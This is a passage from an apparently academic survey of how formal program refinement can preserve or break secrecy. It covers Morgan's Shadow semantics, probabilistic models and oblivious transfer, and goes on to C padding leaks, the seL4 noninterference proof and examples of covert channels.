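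In the specification, the first component shows the length of a message and always passes on 0 as the auxiliary value, so displaying that value is harmless. In the implementation, it shows the encrypted message and passes on the key. The ciphertext alone reveals only the message's length, so the refinement is safe in isolation. In the complete system, however, the observer sees both the ciphertext and the key, and can read the message.

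In ordinary refinement, refining a component always refines the program that contains it. When refinement must also preserve security, a refined component that is secure on its own may not be secure within the program. Santen and colleagues give an extra condition, non-disclosure, that is necessary and sufficient for it to be secure there. Teams can build on the earlier analysis of the component when they check this condition, but they can no longer work entirely independently.

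### Designs that are hard to build

Heisel and colleagues also argue that the changes Mantel's operators make are difficult to predict and may be difficult to carry out, so the resulting design may be hard to build. In their own approach, developers construct the implementation themselves and are responsible for making it satisfy the condition.

The delivery example supports this criticism. The lenient operator forbids a confidential order from arriving if the van has left first. A company can refuse to process such an order, but it cannot stop a customer from sending one. In the model, the system can block the event, and the operator does not check whether the real system can do so. For some properties, designers can avoid this problem by using an operator that leaves inputs alone, such as Mantel's operator for forward correctability.

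Developers also don't have to accept whatever an operator produces. Mantel notes that they can use the operators to check a refinement that someone has already designed. Heisel and colleagues' method can show that an implementation leaks, but it does not suggest a secure alternative, whereas an operator always returns a secure design that the developer can at least examine.

### Refining processes instead of traces

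In *Refinement Operators and Information Flow Security*, Bossi, Focardi and colleagues extend unwinding to a process notation in which the same event can lead from one state to several others. Mantel's model allows only one next state for each event.

In their notion of refinement, each abstract state corresponds to at most one concrete state and must be able to imitate its every step. Their general unwinding condition requires that whenever a high event leads from a state F to a state G, a permitted route also leads from F to a state that looks like G to the low user. Different definitions of "permitted route" and "looks like" produce different security properties. A single theorem shows, for all of these properties, that a refinement preserving both relations preserves the corresponding property.

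The running example is a memory cell that holds a secret bit. High users can read and write it, while low users can only write to it. The cell is secure because a low user can perform the same actions whether it holds 0 or 1. A developer then refines the cell so that low users can only reset it to 0, and only when it holds 1, perhaps because resetting a 0 changes nothing. A low user can now learn the bit by attempting a reset and seeing whether it succeeds. Allowing the reset in both states fixes the leak and follows the rule that any change to low behaviour must apply to all equivalent states.

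### Leaking no more than the specification

The methods of Mantel and of Bossi and colleagues start from a specification that already satisfies a security property. Alur, Černý and Zdancewic drop this requirement in *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement* and ask only that the implementation reveal no more than the specification does.

The developer lists the facts that matter, such as "h is 1", and states which runs look alike to the observer. After each run, the observer knows that a fact is true, knows that it is false, or cannot tell. An implementation is a secrecy-preserving refinement if each of its runs looks like some run of the specification that lets the observer determine at least as many of the listed facts. The implementation may therefore reveal a fact after a given observation if the specification also does.

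One example comes from the game Battleship, in which a player names a square and the opponent says whether it contains part of a ship. One program stores a three-by-three board as an array and looks up the square directly. Another stores a list of occupied squares for each row. If the list is empty, it answers "no" after four internal steps instead of five, so someone who can count the steps can learn from a single question that the whole row is empty. The second program is therefore a secrecy-preserving refinement of the first for an observer who sees only the answers, but not for one who can also count the steps.

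Alur and colleagues use two tests to prove that a refinement is safe. Every visible trace of the implementation must be a trace of the specification, as usual. The implementation must also *simulate* the specification, meaning that it can match each of the specification's steps while keeping the listed facts the same. The second test ensures that every run that helps hide a secret in the specification has a counterpart in the implementation. It rejects `v := h`, which can't match the step in which h is 0 and v becomes 1.

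Together, however, the tests require the specification and the implementation to have the same visible traces. They therefore cannot show that `v := 0` is a safe refinement of `v :∈ {0, 1}`, because `v := 0` never produces 1. The refinement is safe under the definition, since seeing a 0 reveals nothing about h in either program. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are sufficient but not necessary. A developer who wants to fix the value of a visible choice must prove the refinement safe another way.

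Tightened definitions of refinement are often too strict. Banks describes a general rule that he and Jacob published in 2010. It forbids refinements that let low users infer more about behaviour marked as secret, but he concedes that it also forbids some harmless ones.

### What each method asks of the developer

Each method requires information that an ordinary refinement proof does not.

| Method | What the developer supplies | If the proposed refinement is unsafe |
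|---|---|---|
| Mantel | Equivalent states, a proof of the unwinding conditions and a list of steps to remove | The operator removes more steps, or fewer |
| Heisel and colleagues | A window for each layer, a translation between layers and probabilities | The developer redesigns the implementation |
| Bossi and colleagues | A specification that meets an unwinding condition, and a refinement that preserves its two relations | The developer changes the refinement |
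| Alur and colleagues | A list of facts, the observer's view and a simulation | The developer redesigns the implementation or looks for another proof |

Mantel's method requires little extra work if the developer was going to prove security by unwinding, because the proof already contains the equivalence. Sun and colleagues build on the same idea for operating-system kernels by making each refinement preserve the unwinding conditions.

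Banks warns that developers may not know how likely each behaviour is, and that even if they do, checking a probabilistic property of a realistic system may be infeasible. Heisel and colleagues tried their definition only on a toy example, and expected larger examples to need software support because manipulating the formulas by hand is tedious and error-prone.

Software can do more of the checking in the other two methods. For systems with finitely many states, Bossi and colleagues show that a program can decide whether one process refines another in time proportional to the number of states times the number of steps. Developers must still check separately that the refinement preserves the security relations. Alur and colleagues chose simulation partly because existing verification tools could check it. They prove that the µ-calculus, a logic that covers the requirements standard model checkers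 accept, cannot express secrecy in general, so developers cannot just give those tools the secrecy requirement.

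## Refinement that never reduces the observer's ignorance

The methods of Mantel, Heisel and Alur add a separate security check to ordinary refinement. Morgan's Shadow semantics instead makes the check part of what a program means. Each program state includes the observer's ignorance, the set of secret values that the observer still considers possible, and a refinement may never shrink that set. Programmers can then keep most of the algebraic laws they use for ordinary programs.

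### Five principles

Morgan begins with what programmers need if they are to use refinement on large programs. Someone who changes one part of a program should have to check only that part, not search the rest of the code. This leads to five principles:

1. If one program fragment refines another in isolation, it also does so inside any larger program.
2. Every ordinary refinement that mentions only visible variables remains valid.
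3. Every ordinary refinement that depends only on how fragments are arranged remains valid. For instance, `(A; B); C` means the same as `A; (B; C)`, whatever A, B and C do.
4. Some ordinary refinements that mention hidden variables become invalid.
5. If two expressions are equal at some point in a program, either may replace the other there.

The confidentiality-preserving refinement of Heisel and colleagues does not meet the first principle, because a component that is safe in isolation may leak inside a larger system. The third principle matters when programmers rearrange calls to procedures whose code they cannot read. The fourth permits excluding the step from `v :∈ T` to `v := h`. Morgan accepts that such principles are subjective but defends them as conditions for practical use.

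### What the observer must be able to see

Suppose at first that the observer knows the program text but sees v only before the program starts and after it ends. Morgan shows that the five principles are incompatible with such a weak observer. In the derivation below, `skip` is the command that does nothing, and S ⊑ I means that I refines S.

| Program | Reason for the step |
|---|---|
| `(v := h; v := 0); v :∈ T` | Starting point |
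| = `v := h; (v := 0; v :∈ T)` | Regrouping commands does not change their meaning |
| = `v := h; v :∈ T` | The choice overwrites v, so `v := 0` has no effect |
| ⊑ `v := h; skip` | The choice may leave v as it is |
| = `v := h` | `skip` does nothing |

The last program reveals h. Since a refinement must not reveal anything new, the first program must already have revealed it. It could only have done so between `v := h` and `v := 0`. The theory must therefore assume that the observer remembers visible values after the program overwrites them, an ability known as perfect recall.

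The final `v :∈ T` detects leaks, because if the observer can learn a value, it should be legal to refine the choice so that it assigns that value to v. McIver and Morgan had used similar steps in 2003 to show that a choice not allowed to read h could still end up copying it.

Another derivation concerns the path a program takes. Write `A ⊓ B` for an open choice between running command A and running command B.

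| Program | Reason for the step |
|---|---|
| `(h := 0 ⊓ h := 1); v :∈ {0, 1}` | Starting point |
| = `(h := 0; v :∈ {0, 1}) ⊓ (h := 1; v :∈ {0, 1})` | The last command may move into both branches |
| ⊑ `(h := 0; v := 0) ⊓ (h := 1; v := 1)` | Each branch may settle its own choice of v |
| = `(h := 0; v := h) ⊓ (h := 1; v := h)` | h equals 0 in the left branch and 1 in the right |
| = `(h := 0 ⊓ h := 1); v := h` | The shared command may move out again |

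Again the result reveals h, so the starting program must have revealed it too. The observer could have learned h only by seeing which branch ran. By similar reasoning, `if E then skip else skip` reveals whether E is true, although neither branch does anything.

Morgan compares this stronger observer to someone running the program in a debugger. The observer can pause between any two commands, see which line comes next and read the visible variables. They cannot read hidden variables or pause in the middle of a command.

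What the observer learns about h therefore depends on whether a choice happens inside one command or between two. The command `h :∈ {0, 1}` is atomic, meaning the observer sees it as a single step and cannot tell which value it assigned. In `h := 0 ⊓ h := 1`, the observer sees which of the two commands ran and so knows h. For a visible variable, the two forms are equivalent because the observer can read the result either way.

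### The shadow of a secret

The shadow H is the set of values that h might have, given everything the observer has seen. It consists of the values of h at the end of every run that takes the same path through the program and shows the same visible values along the way. H always contains the actual value of h.

For example, `h :∈ {0, 1} ⊓ h :∈ {1, 2}` has four possible runs, two in each branch. The observer sees which branch was taken but not the value of h, so the shadow H is {0, 1} after the left branch and {1, 2} after the right. If h ends up as 1, H could be either set.

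The program text determines how H changes. In the table, the expression E and the set X may both depend on v and h.

| Command | New shadow |
|---|---|
| `v := E` | The values in H for which E gives the result now visible in v |
| `v :∈ X` | The values in H for which X contains the result now visible in v |
| `h := E` | All results of E as h ranges over H |
| `h :∈ X` | All members of X as h ranges over H |

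Assigning to a visible variable can shrink the shadow H or leave it unchanged, while assigning to a hidden variable replaces H. A conditional first removes from H every value that would have led to the branch not taken. For `A ⊓ B`, the rules apply to whichever command runs, and for `A; B` they apply to each command in turn.

For `h :∈ {0, 1}`, the set X is {0, 1} whatever h was before, so the new shadow is {0, 1} whether h becomes 0 or 1. For `h := 0 ⊓ h := 1`, the left branch always sets h to 0, so the shadow becomes {0}, and the right branch likewise makes it {1}. Both programs can set h to either value, but only the first, which chooses atomically, keeps that value secret.

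| Program | Final shadow | What the observer knows about h |
|---|---|---|
| `h :∈ {0, 1}; v :∈ {h, 1 − h}` | {0, 1} | Only that it is 0 or 1 |
| `h :∈ {0, 1}; (v := h ⊓ v := 1 − h)` | {0} or {1} | Its exact value |
| `h :∈ {0, 1, 2, 3}; v := h mod 2` | {0, 2} or {1, 3} | Whether it is odd or even |
| `h :∈ {0, 1, 2, 3}; v := h mod 2; v := 0` | {0, 2} or {1, 3} | Whether it is odd or even |

In the first row, h appears in the choice of v, but the two options are always the same, so v reveals nothing about h. In the second row, the observer sees which assignment ran and can work backwards from v to h. The last row shows perfect recall, because setting v to 0 does not restore the values that the previous command removed from H.

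### The refinement order

An outcome of a program now has three parts, written (v, h, H). The new definition of refinement is:

I refines S if, from every starting state, for each outcome (v, h, H₁) of I there is an outcome (v, h, H₂) of S with H₂ ⊆ H₁.

The implementation may drop outcomes, as in ordinary refinement. In each outcome it keeps, v and h must be values that the specification could have produced together, and H must stay the same or grow.

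The definition compares h even though the observer cannot see it. Morgan explains why with the programs `h := 0` and `h :∈ {0, 1}`. If the definition ignored h, the second program would refine the first, because its shadow is larger. But if the next command is `v := h`, the second program can display a 1 and the first cannot.

The three parts also have to match within a single outcome. One of Morgan's programs reveals h when v is 0 and conceals it when v is 1, and another does the opposite. Listing their possible values and shadows separately would not distinguish them. But if the next command is `if v = 0 then h :∈ {0, 1}`, the first program always ends with h concealed, while the second still reveals it when v is 1. Morgan also shows that the definition is no stricter than necessary, because whenever it rejects a refinement, there is some larger program in which the difference matters.

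The order treats visible and hidden choices differently. A programmer may refine `v :∈ {0, 1}` to `v := 0`, which leaves H unchanged, but may not refine `h :∈ {0, 1}` to `h := 0`, because {0} does not contain {0, 1}. This rules out destroying a secret by fixing its value, and also replacing the random key of the one-bit cipher with `k := 0`, provided the program declares k as hidden. Declaring variables visible or hidden therefore captures much of Jürjens's distinction, since the order treats visible choices as underspecification and atomic hidden ones as required unpredictability.

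A refinement may also turn a visible choice into a hidden one. For instance, `h :∈ {0, 1}` refines `h := 0 ⊓ h := 1`, because it merges the shadows {0} and {1} into {0, 1}. Morgan calls this the essence of security refinement.

### Why `v := h` no longer refines `v :∈ T`

Let T be {0, 1}, and suppose that h is 1 and the observer initially knows nothing about it, so H is {0, 1}.

1. The specification `v :∈ T` has the outcomes (0, 1, {0, 1}) and (1, 1, {0, 1}). The set T does not depend on h, so seeing v removes nothing from H.
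2. The implementation `v := h` sets v to 1. Only h = 1 gives that result, so its one outcome is (1, 1, {1}).
3. The only outcome of the specification with the same v and h is (1, 1, {0, 1}). Its shadow is not a subset of {1}, so the refinement fails.

The constant `v := 0` passes because the specification allows its outcome, (0, 1, {0, 1}). Alur and colleagues' tests could not establish this. If the observer already knew that h was 1, H would be {1} from the start, and `v := h` would be acceptable in that state because it would reveal nothing new.

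Morgan proves more generally that an atomic command that chooses v and leaves h unchanged refines `v :∈ T` exactly when its possible values of v are all in T and are the same for every h. The second condition is generalized noninterference, so among such commands the refinement order includes exactly the secure refinements.

The Shadow matches noninterference less exactly for programs that change h, because it protects the final value of h, while most definitions of noninterference protect the initial one. Under the usual definitions, `h := 0` is secure and `v := h; h :∈ T` is not. Under the Shadow the reverse is true, since the second program gives h a fresh value after revealing the old one. To protect the initial value, a programmer can leave h unchanged and have the program work on a hidden copy.

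Morgan's order compares two programs and does not require either to be free of leaks. Suppose a specification takes two hidden salaries, h₁ and h₂, and publishes their sum. An attacker might supply h₁ twice, so that the program publishes 2 × h₁. Under Morgan's order, this version is not a refinement, because it reveals more about h₁ than the sum does. The client still has to judge whether the specification itself publishes too much, since the theory sets no limit on that.

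### Knowledge and possibility

Programmers often reason about statements that hold before and after a command, instead of listing outcomes. Morgan adds two operators for such statements. K φ means that the observer knows φ, that is, φ is true for every value in H. P φ means that the observer considers φ possible, that is, φ is true for at least one value in H. For example, if H is {0, 2}, K(h is even) and P(h = 0) are true, but K(h = 0) is false.

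In ordinary programming, an implementation must preserve everything the specification guarantees, but that rule is too strict for statements about knowledge. The observer is certain to know h after `h := 0 ⊓ h := 1`, but does not know it after `h :∈ {0, 1}`. The second program breaks a guarantee of the first, but only by revealing less about h.

Morgan therefore counts only statements that remain true when H grows. These can be statements that something is possible or that the observer does not know it, but not that the observer knows it. One program refines another in this logical sense exactly when it refines the other under the order on outcomes.

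The statement P(h = 0) is enough to exclude `v := h` as a refinement of `v :∈ T`. If the observer considers 0 possible before `v :∈ T`, they still do afterwards. But if h is 1 and H is {0, 1}, the observer considers 0 possible before `v := h` and rules it out afterwards, because they see that v is 1. In general, after `v := h` the observer considers a value C possible only if h is C.

### Deriving oblivious transfer

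To show that the restricted order still allows useful developments, Morgan derives a protocol by the cryptographer Ronald Rivest. Alice has two messages, m₀ and m₁, of equal length, and Bob wants one of them. He should learn nothing about the other, and Alice should not find out which he chose. The specification is `m := m_c`, where c is 0 or 1 according to Bob's choice.

Alice and Bob are in different places, so neither can carry out this command alone. A trusted helper, Ted, makes the protocol possible:

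1. Ted gives Alice two random strings, r₀ and r₁. He tosses a coin to get a bit d, gives Bob d and the string r_d, and takes no further part.
2. Bob sends Alice the bit e = c xor d.
3. Alice sends back f₀ = m₀ xor r_e and f₁ = m₁ xor r_(1−e).
4. Bob recovers his message as f_c xor r_d.

Suppose m₀ is 0110, m₁ is 1011, r₀ is 1100 and r₁ is 0101. Bob wants m₀, so c is 0. Ted's coin gives d = 1, so Bob holds r₁ and sends e = 1. Alice replies with f₀ = 0110 xor 0101 = 0011 and f₁ = 1011 xor 1100 = 0111. Bob computes 0011 xor 0101 = 0110, which is m₀. He would need r₀ to read m₁, but Ted never gave it to him.

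The security argument relies on what Morgan calls the Encryption Lemma. Suppose a program picks a hidden key, encrypts a secret with it and publishes the result. If the set of possible ciphertexts is the same for every secret, the block refines `skip`, so publishing the ciphertext reveals nothing about the secret. Xor with a random string of the same length meets the condition.

The derivation takes Bob's point of view, treating Alice's messages and strings as hidden. It starts with `m := m_c` and inserts a `skip`, which the lemma allows Morgan to replace with the choice of r₀ and r₁ and the publication of f₀ and f₁. Bob learns nothing extra from his string r_d, because he could calculate it from f_c and the message he is entitled to. Morgan then puts the steps in their proper order and replaces m_c with the equal expression f_c xor r_d.

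Every step is a refinement, so Bob learns no more about the two messages from the protocol than from the specification `m := m_c`. The proof does not assume that the messages are unrelated. If Bob already knows that they are identical, he learns both, but he would also learn both from the specification.

A simpler implementation sends Bob both messages and lets him keep one. Ordinary refinement permits this because m ends up with the right value. Morgan's order rules it out if the program copies the unwanted message into a variable that Bob can see.

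The derivation covers only what Bob learns. What Alice learns needs a separate argument, though the same lemma gives reason to expect it to succeed, since e is Bob's choice encrypted with a bit that Alice does not know. The model also assumes that everyone follows the protocol.

### Whether the stronger observer is realistic

An observer who sees only the final output of a program on a locked machine lacks perfect recall and cannot see which branches the program took. The Shadow is too strict for that observer, because it treats `v := h; v := 0` as a leak even if nobody could have read v between the two assignments.

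The assumption fits distributed systems much better. McIver, Meinicke and Morgan (2010), in *Compositional closure for Bayes Risk in probabilistic noninterference*, point out that a program may send a variable's intermediate value over an insecure channel, where an eavesdropper can record it. The eavesdropper may also work out which branch ran by seeing which request an agent receives. In the oblivious transfer protocol, f₀ and f₁ are messages, and overwriting a variable would not make Bob forget them.

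Morgan provides brackets, written `{{ }}`, for code that runs unobserved. The observer sees only the state before and after the bracketed code, so `{{v := h; v := 0}}` reveals nothing and `{{h := 0 ⊓ h := 1}}` means the same as `h :∈ {0, 1}`. But programmers may not refine the code inside, because they could then reduce `h := 0 ⊓ h := 1` to `h := 0` and destroy the secret.

McIver's *The Secret Art of Computer Programming* gives a rule for splitting a bracketed sequence into separately bracketed parts. The split is safe when the value of v at that point can be worked out from its initial and final values. `{{v := h; v := 0}}` does not meet this condition, because the value v held between the two assignments can't be worked out from its initial value and the final 0.

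The brackets are a reasonable compromise, but they move part of the security argument outside the theory. A programmer who writes them claims that no observer can look inside them, and someone has to check that claim against the real machine. Anyone who leaves them out must accept the stronger observer or give up one of the five principles.

Morgan argues that long programs can still be useful under perfect recall, even though leaks accumulate and nothing can erase them, because the observer can become ignorant of the *current* secret again. After revealing h, a program may choose a new hidden value for it, and the observer then knows only the old one.

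### When some secrets are much likelier than others

A shadow lists the possible secrets without their probabilities, so the Shadow semantics has the same weakness as generalized noninterference. It treats the atomic command `v :∈ {h, 1 − h}` as harmless because both values of the secret bit h remain possible, even if the machine that runs the command nearly always chooses h.

In their 2010 model, McIver and colleagues replace the set H with a probability distribution. One of their examples has three boxes. Box 0 contains two black balls, box 1 has one of each colour, and box 2 has two white balls. The program secretly picks a box at random, draws a ball from it and shows the colour.

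| Colour shown | Probability | Possible boxes | Probability of each box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1/2 | 0 and 1 | 2/3 for box 0, 1/3 for box 1 |
| White | 1/2 | 1 and 2 | 1/3 for box 1, 2/3 for box 2 |

The Shadow records only the third column. The probabilistic model also records the second and fourth, using a hyperdistribution, a distribution over what the observer might see and then believe. After seeing the ball, an observer who guesses the most likely box is right two times in three, up from one in three before.

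An implementation may give the observer no better chance of guessing h than its specification does, yet give a better chance when both are used inside the same larger program. Comparing these chances is therefore not enough to show that the implementation is secure. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. One program reveals whether h is 0, and another reveals whether h is odd. In both cases, the observer's best guess is right half the time. If the next command reveals whether h is odd, the chance rises to three quarters for the first program but stays at one half for the second.

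McIver and colleagues therefore require the chance to be no higher in *every* surrounding program. They prove that this order also respects three other measures of uncertainty, including the Shannon entropy used to calculate mutual information, although the measures can give conflicting results when applied to a program in isolation.

*Hidden-Markov Program Algebra with iteration* (McIver, Meinicke and Morgan, 2011) extends the model to programs with loops and applies it to repeated password guessing. The extended model keeps perfect recall. If ÷ means division that drops the remainder, `v := h ÷ 4` refines `v := h ÷ 2; v := v ÷ 2`, but not vice versa. Both programs end with the same v, but the longer one lets the observer tell h = 1 from h = 3 after its first step.

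These models solve the problem of unequal likelihoods, but every choice in them has stated probabilities. They therefore have no counterpart of `v :∈ T`, which leaves the probabilities to the implementer. The original refinement paradox concerns this kind of open choice. In 2010, McIver and colleagues described combining secrecy, probability and open choices in one theory as a long-term aim.

### When a proof about sets is enough

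Sets are easier to reason about than probabilities, particularly for software. Hoang, McIver and colleagues (2014), in *Abstractions of non-interference security*, ask when a proof about sets also settles the probabilities. They start with a pair of programs for which it does not:

- Choose h at random from 0, 1 and 2, then set v to `h mod 2`.
- Toss two hidden coins. If they differ, set h and v to 1. Otherwise choose h at random from 0 and 2, and set v to 0.

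Both programs leave the shadow {1} when v is 1 and {0, 2} when v is 0, so they are equal in the Shadow model. But v is 1 with probability one third in the first program and one half in the second. The observer therefore learns the exact value of h more often in the second program, and their best guess is right with probability three quarters instead of two thirds.

Hoang and colleagues prove that two programs with the same shadows also have the same probabilities under the following conditions:

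- All possible secrets are equally likely at the start.
- Neither program changes the secret.
- After any observation, the secrets that remain possible are still equally likely.
- In at least one of the programs, different observations leave sets of secrets that do not overlap.

The coin program fails because it assigns a new value to h. The box program also fails, because box 1 remains possible after either colour and the remaining boxes are not equally likely.

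When the conditions hold, the observer's chance of guessing the secret is the number of different shadows divided by the number of values the secret can take. For example, if the secret has four possible values, revealing whether it is odd gives two shadows, so the chance is 2/4.

The theorem covers programs with equal shadows, not every refinement that the Shadow allows, but Hoang and colleagues report that it applies to several well-known protocols, including oblivious transfer. It requires the random bits in those protocols to be uniform, so Ted would still have to use fair coins.

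Hoang and colleagues also automated Shadow proofs with Rodin, a tool that breaks a refinement proof into many small obligations and tries to prove each one. They tested it on three protocols. In the lovers' protocol, two people learn only whether their interest is mutual. Private information retrieval lets someone look up a database entry without the database's operator learning which one. The dining cryptographers protocol lets a group find out whether one of them paid for dinner, but not who.

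| Protocol | Obligations | Proved automatically | Needed human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovers' protocol | 148 | 117 | 31 |
| Private information retrieval | 449 | 406 | 43 |
| Dining cryptographers | 246 | 228 | 18 |

The dining cryptographers protocol exposed a mistake in how Hoang and colleagues first set up the proofs. Each pair of the three cryptographers tosses a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then xors their two coins with a bit that is 1 if they paid, and announces the result. Every coin appears in two announcements and cancels out, so the xor of all three announcements shows whether one of the cryptographers paid.

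The first version of the proof treated the announcements as revealing nothing and placed the whole disclosure in a later command that computed the result. The proof failed because anyone who has heard the third announcement can already work out the result. Hoang and colleagues then had the tool update the shadow separately from the ordinary variables, so the disclosure could happen at the third announcement.

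### A shadow for a whole system

In the 2026 revision of *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework*, Kammüller adapts the idea to models of whole systems that include people, places and access rules. The framework is built in Isabelle, the proof tool Cock used for pGCL.

The running example is a public website that tracks aircraft. Planes avoid certain locations for security reasons, and the list of those locations is secret. If the website shows a plane making a detour, anyone watching can infer that the location it avoided is on the list. The secure version of the model shows the plane on its planned route and stores its real position in a hidden component.

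Kammüller gives each secret component a shadow that initially contains every value the component could have. The shadow shrinks if a step lets something visible depend on the secret. The system is secure if no step shrinks a shadow, and Kammüller proves in Isabelle that the secure version of the website meets this condition. A proof on paper shows that the condition is equivalent to noninterference. Isabelle's logic cannot express that general result because it covers components of many types at once.

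A small addition to the website brings the paradox back. Suppose a developer adds a public display of each plane's speed, calculated from its real position. If the map shows a plane moving one square east when it actually detours one square east and one north, the display gives a speed of 2 instead of 1, and the mismatch reveals the detour. The new system refines the old one under the framework's ordinary definition, but it violates noninterference.

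Kammüller proves that a refinement is secure if the function that maps its states to abstract states meets two conditions. The function must map each shadow in the refined system to the corresponding abstract shadow, and it must never map two different shadows to the same one. The speed display fails the first condition because it shrinks the refined system's shadows while the abstract ones stay the same.

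The theorem also excludes some safe refinements. In one example, a developer adds a secret list of sensitive flights, and a plane makes a hidden detour only if both the flight and the location are sensitive. Nothing leaks, but the new secret has no counterpart in the abstract system, so the translation cannot keep all the shadows distinct.

Kammüller's condition is also stricter than Morgan's because the abstract system must not leak anything. Oblivious transfer would fail this condition, since its specification deliberately gives Bob one of Alice's secrets. Developers must also work out the refined system's shadows before they can apply the theorem, so the theorem saves them only part of the work of a new security proof.

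## Verified kernels and compiled programs

Even when a specification protects a secret, real software can leak it in two ways. A programmer or compiler may settle an open choice with a value that depends on the secret, as `v := h` does. The implementation may also show the observer a detail that the specification omits, such as an error code or a half-finished update. Requiring low determinism prevents the first kind of leak but not the second.

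### Leftover memory in padding bytes

C programs group related values in structures. The SEI, a software research institute at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a structure with an integer a, a character b and another integer c. On most machines, a and c take four bytes each and b takes one. Processors often handle a four-byte number best when its address is a multiple of four, so the compiler inserts three unused padding bytes after b. The structure then occupies twelve bytes, although the program assigns values to only nine.

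The C standard lets a structure's padding bytes take "unspecified values" whenever a program stores something in the structure. For three bytes of padding, this is `v :∈ T` in the present notation, where v is the padding and T contains all 16,777,216 possible values. NCC Group's *Padding the struct* (2019) explains that a function gets space for its structures by moving a pointer, without clearing the space, so the padding holds whatever earlier functions wrote there. If they wrote a secret h there, the result is `v := h`.

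The leftover bytes leak when an operating-system kernel copies the whole structure to a user program. Linux developers have fixed this mistake several times in *xfrm_user*, the file that lets user programs manage encrypted network connections. Krause (2012) cleared a structure that had leaked seven padding bytes on 64-bit PCs and three on 32-bit ones, even though the source code was the same. Krause (2017) fixed a similar leak in the function that reports expired connections.

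In April 2026, Kroah-Hartman repaired a third function in *xfrm_user*, which never cleared the three padding bytes after a one-byte field. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-31671* (2026) reproduces the public vulnerability record for that leak. Mondoo reproduces another record, about the function that reports expired policies. That function is nearly identical to the one Krause fixed in 2017, but nobody had added to it the line he added there.

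These leaks are small. Red Hat's *CVE-2016-4578* describes one in which the kernel's sound code sends users eight padding bytes in a 32-byte structure, and rates its security impact low. The SEI also rates the general problem low in severity, but warns that leftover bits may contain a kernel memory address that an attacker could reconstruct.

The usual fix is to fill the structure with zeros before setting its members. According to the SEI, the C standard does not guarantee that this works. To store 2 in a one-byte member, a compiler may put 2 in the lowest byte of a register whose other bytes still hold secret data, then write the whole register to memory, which puts the secret data in the padding that the program has just cleared. One safer method is to declare the padding bytes as named members, set them to zero, and have the compiler check that it has added no others. The program then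 specifies the value of every byte, leaving none for the compiler to choose.

A compiler that copies secret register contents into padding still conforms to the standard. A proof of generalized noninterference for source code that leaves the padding unspecified would therefore not cover the compiled program, even if the compiler were correct. The source program would already fail low determinism, because the user can see bytes whose values the program does not fix.

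Both requirements assume that the specification includes the padding, as the C standard does. A kernel programmer who thinks of the structure as three numbers is working from a specification that omits the padding, and in that case the leak comes from the omission.

### Removing visible choices from the seL4 specification

seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating-system kernel that leaves most services to ordinary programs. It can divide a computer into partitions and control which of them may send information to which. Its developers had spent about 25 person-years proving that its C code refines an abstract specification. They then wanted to prove secrecy for the specification and let refinement carry the result down to the code.

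*Noninterference for Operating System Kernels* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2012) uses a definition of secrecy that makes this possible. Its main condition compares two states that look the same to a partition d and to the scheduler, and also to the running partition if that partition may send information to d. Every possible outcome of the next step, from either state, must then look the same to d.

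When the two states are identical, they look the same to every partition, so any two outcomes of a step from that state must look the same to d. No partition may therefore observe the result of a choice the specification leaves open. This amounts to low determinism for every partition, so refinement preserves the condition.

By then Murray and colleagues had proved confidentiality for 98 per cent of the functions in the specification, in under 15 person-months. The remaining functions were too abstract for the proof because they left some choices open, and those choices might conceal a use of confidential information.

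Murray, Matichuk and colleagues completed the work in *seL4* (2013). In several places, the kernel's C code used data in its memory to make a choice that user programs could see. The specification left out that data and allowed any choice. The team added the missing detail to the specification and proved again that the code refines it.

Suppose a specification lets the kernel give a program any free slot in a table, but the code always gives out the lowest one. A program that receives slot 3 learns that slots 1 and 2 are taken. This is harmless if the table belongs to one partition, but it can leak information if several partitions share the table. Including the "lowest free slot" rule in the specification lets its writers check which case applies.

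Choices that no partition can see could stay open. One example is how the kernel assigns the hardware's identifiers for address spaces.

The proof also uncovered leaks unrelated to open choices. seL4 deletes an object when the last permission to use it disappears, so a partition giving up its permission might find out whether another partition still had one. Murray and colleagues require whoever sets up the system to store a spare copy of every permission that crosses a partition boundary where no partition can reach it, so that no partition can delete the last copy. They also require all interrupts except the timer's to be off, so programs must keep checking devices. Apart from one minor simplification, the only change to the C code was a scheduler that gives the partitions turns in a fixed order.

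The result covers some details that the specification omits. If the kernel used undescribed parts of its memory to decide something a partition could see, the decision would appear in the specification as a visible open choice, and the proof would fail.

However, the proof may not cover details that the kernel never reads. Murray and colleagues imagine moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgetting to clear them when the kernel switches partitions. One partition could then use those registers to pass data to the next, and the proof might still hold. The proof also leaves out most timing effects, including delays caused by shared caches.

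### A queue that reports when it is full

Sun and colleagues show how an added detail can turn a secure design into a leaking program. In their example, threads on a multicore machine exchange messages. Thread t₁ may send information to t₂, t₂ to t₃, and t₃ to t₁, but no other flows are allowed. In the specification, `send` checks this policy and, if the receiver's queue has room, adds the message in an indivisible step. If the queue is full, `send` discards the message without telling the sender.

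A secure implementation does what the specification does in smaller steps, using a lock to keep other threads away from the queue. An insecure one returns an error code when the queue is full. An ordinary refinement proof may compare only the messages in the queues and ignore the error code, which the specification lacks. Both implementations then count as refinements.

The error code lets t₂ send information to t₁, which the policy forbids. Suppose t₂'s queue is full. Thread t₂ removes a message to signal a 1 or leaves the queue alone to signal a 0. Thread t₁ then tries to send a message and learns the bit from whether it gets an error.

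Checking the specification for low determinism would not have exposed this leak, because the specification determines exactly what `send` does to the queue. The leak appears only when someone includes the error code in what t₁ can see.

### Updates that another processor can catch

The insecure `send` has a second flaw. Before it checks the policy, it adds 1 to a counter of attempts to reach the receiver, and it subtracts 1 again if the policy forbids the message. Suppose t₂ tries to send a forbidden message to t₁ when t₁'s counter is 5. The counter goes to 6 and then back to 5. Because the counter is the same before and after the call, a proof that compares only those two states can't detect the change, but t₁ may be running on another processor and read the 6.

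The seL4 proof assumes a single processor, so this problem does not arise. On a multicore machine, other processors keep running during a kernel call, and a refinement proof that treats the call as one step omits the intermediate states they could observe.

Locks do not always solve the problem. *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. The hypervisor keeps a page table for each virtual machine, which lists the physical memory that the machine may use. Before changing an entry, the hypervisor takes a lock that keeps its own code on other processors from interfering. But the processor's memory hardware can read the table at any time, regardless of the lock.

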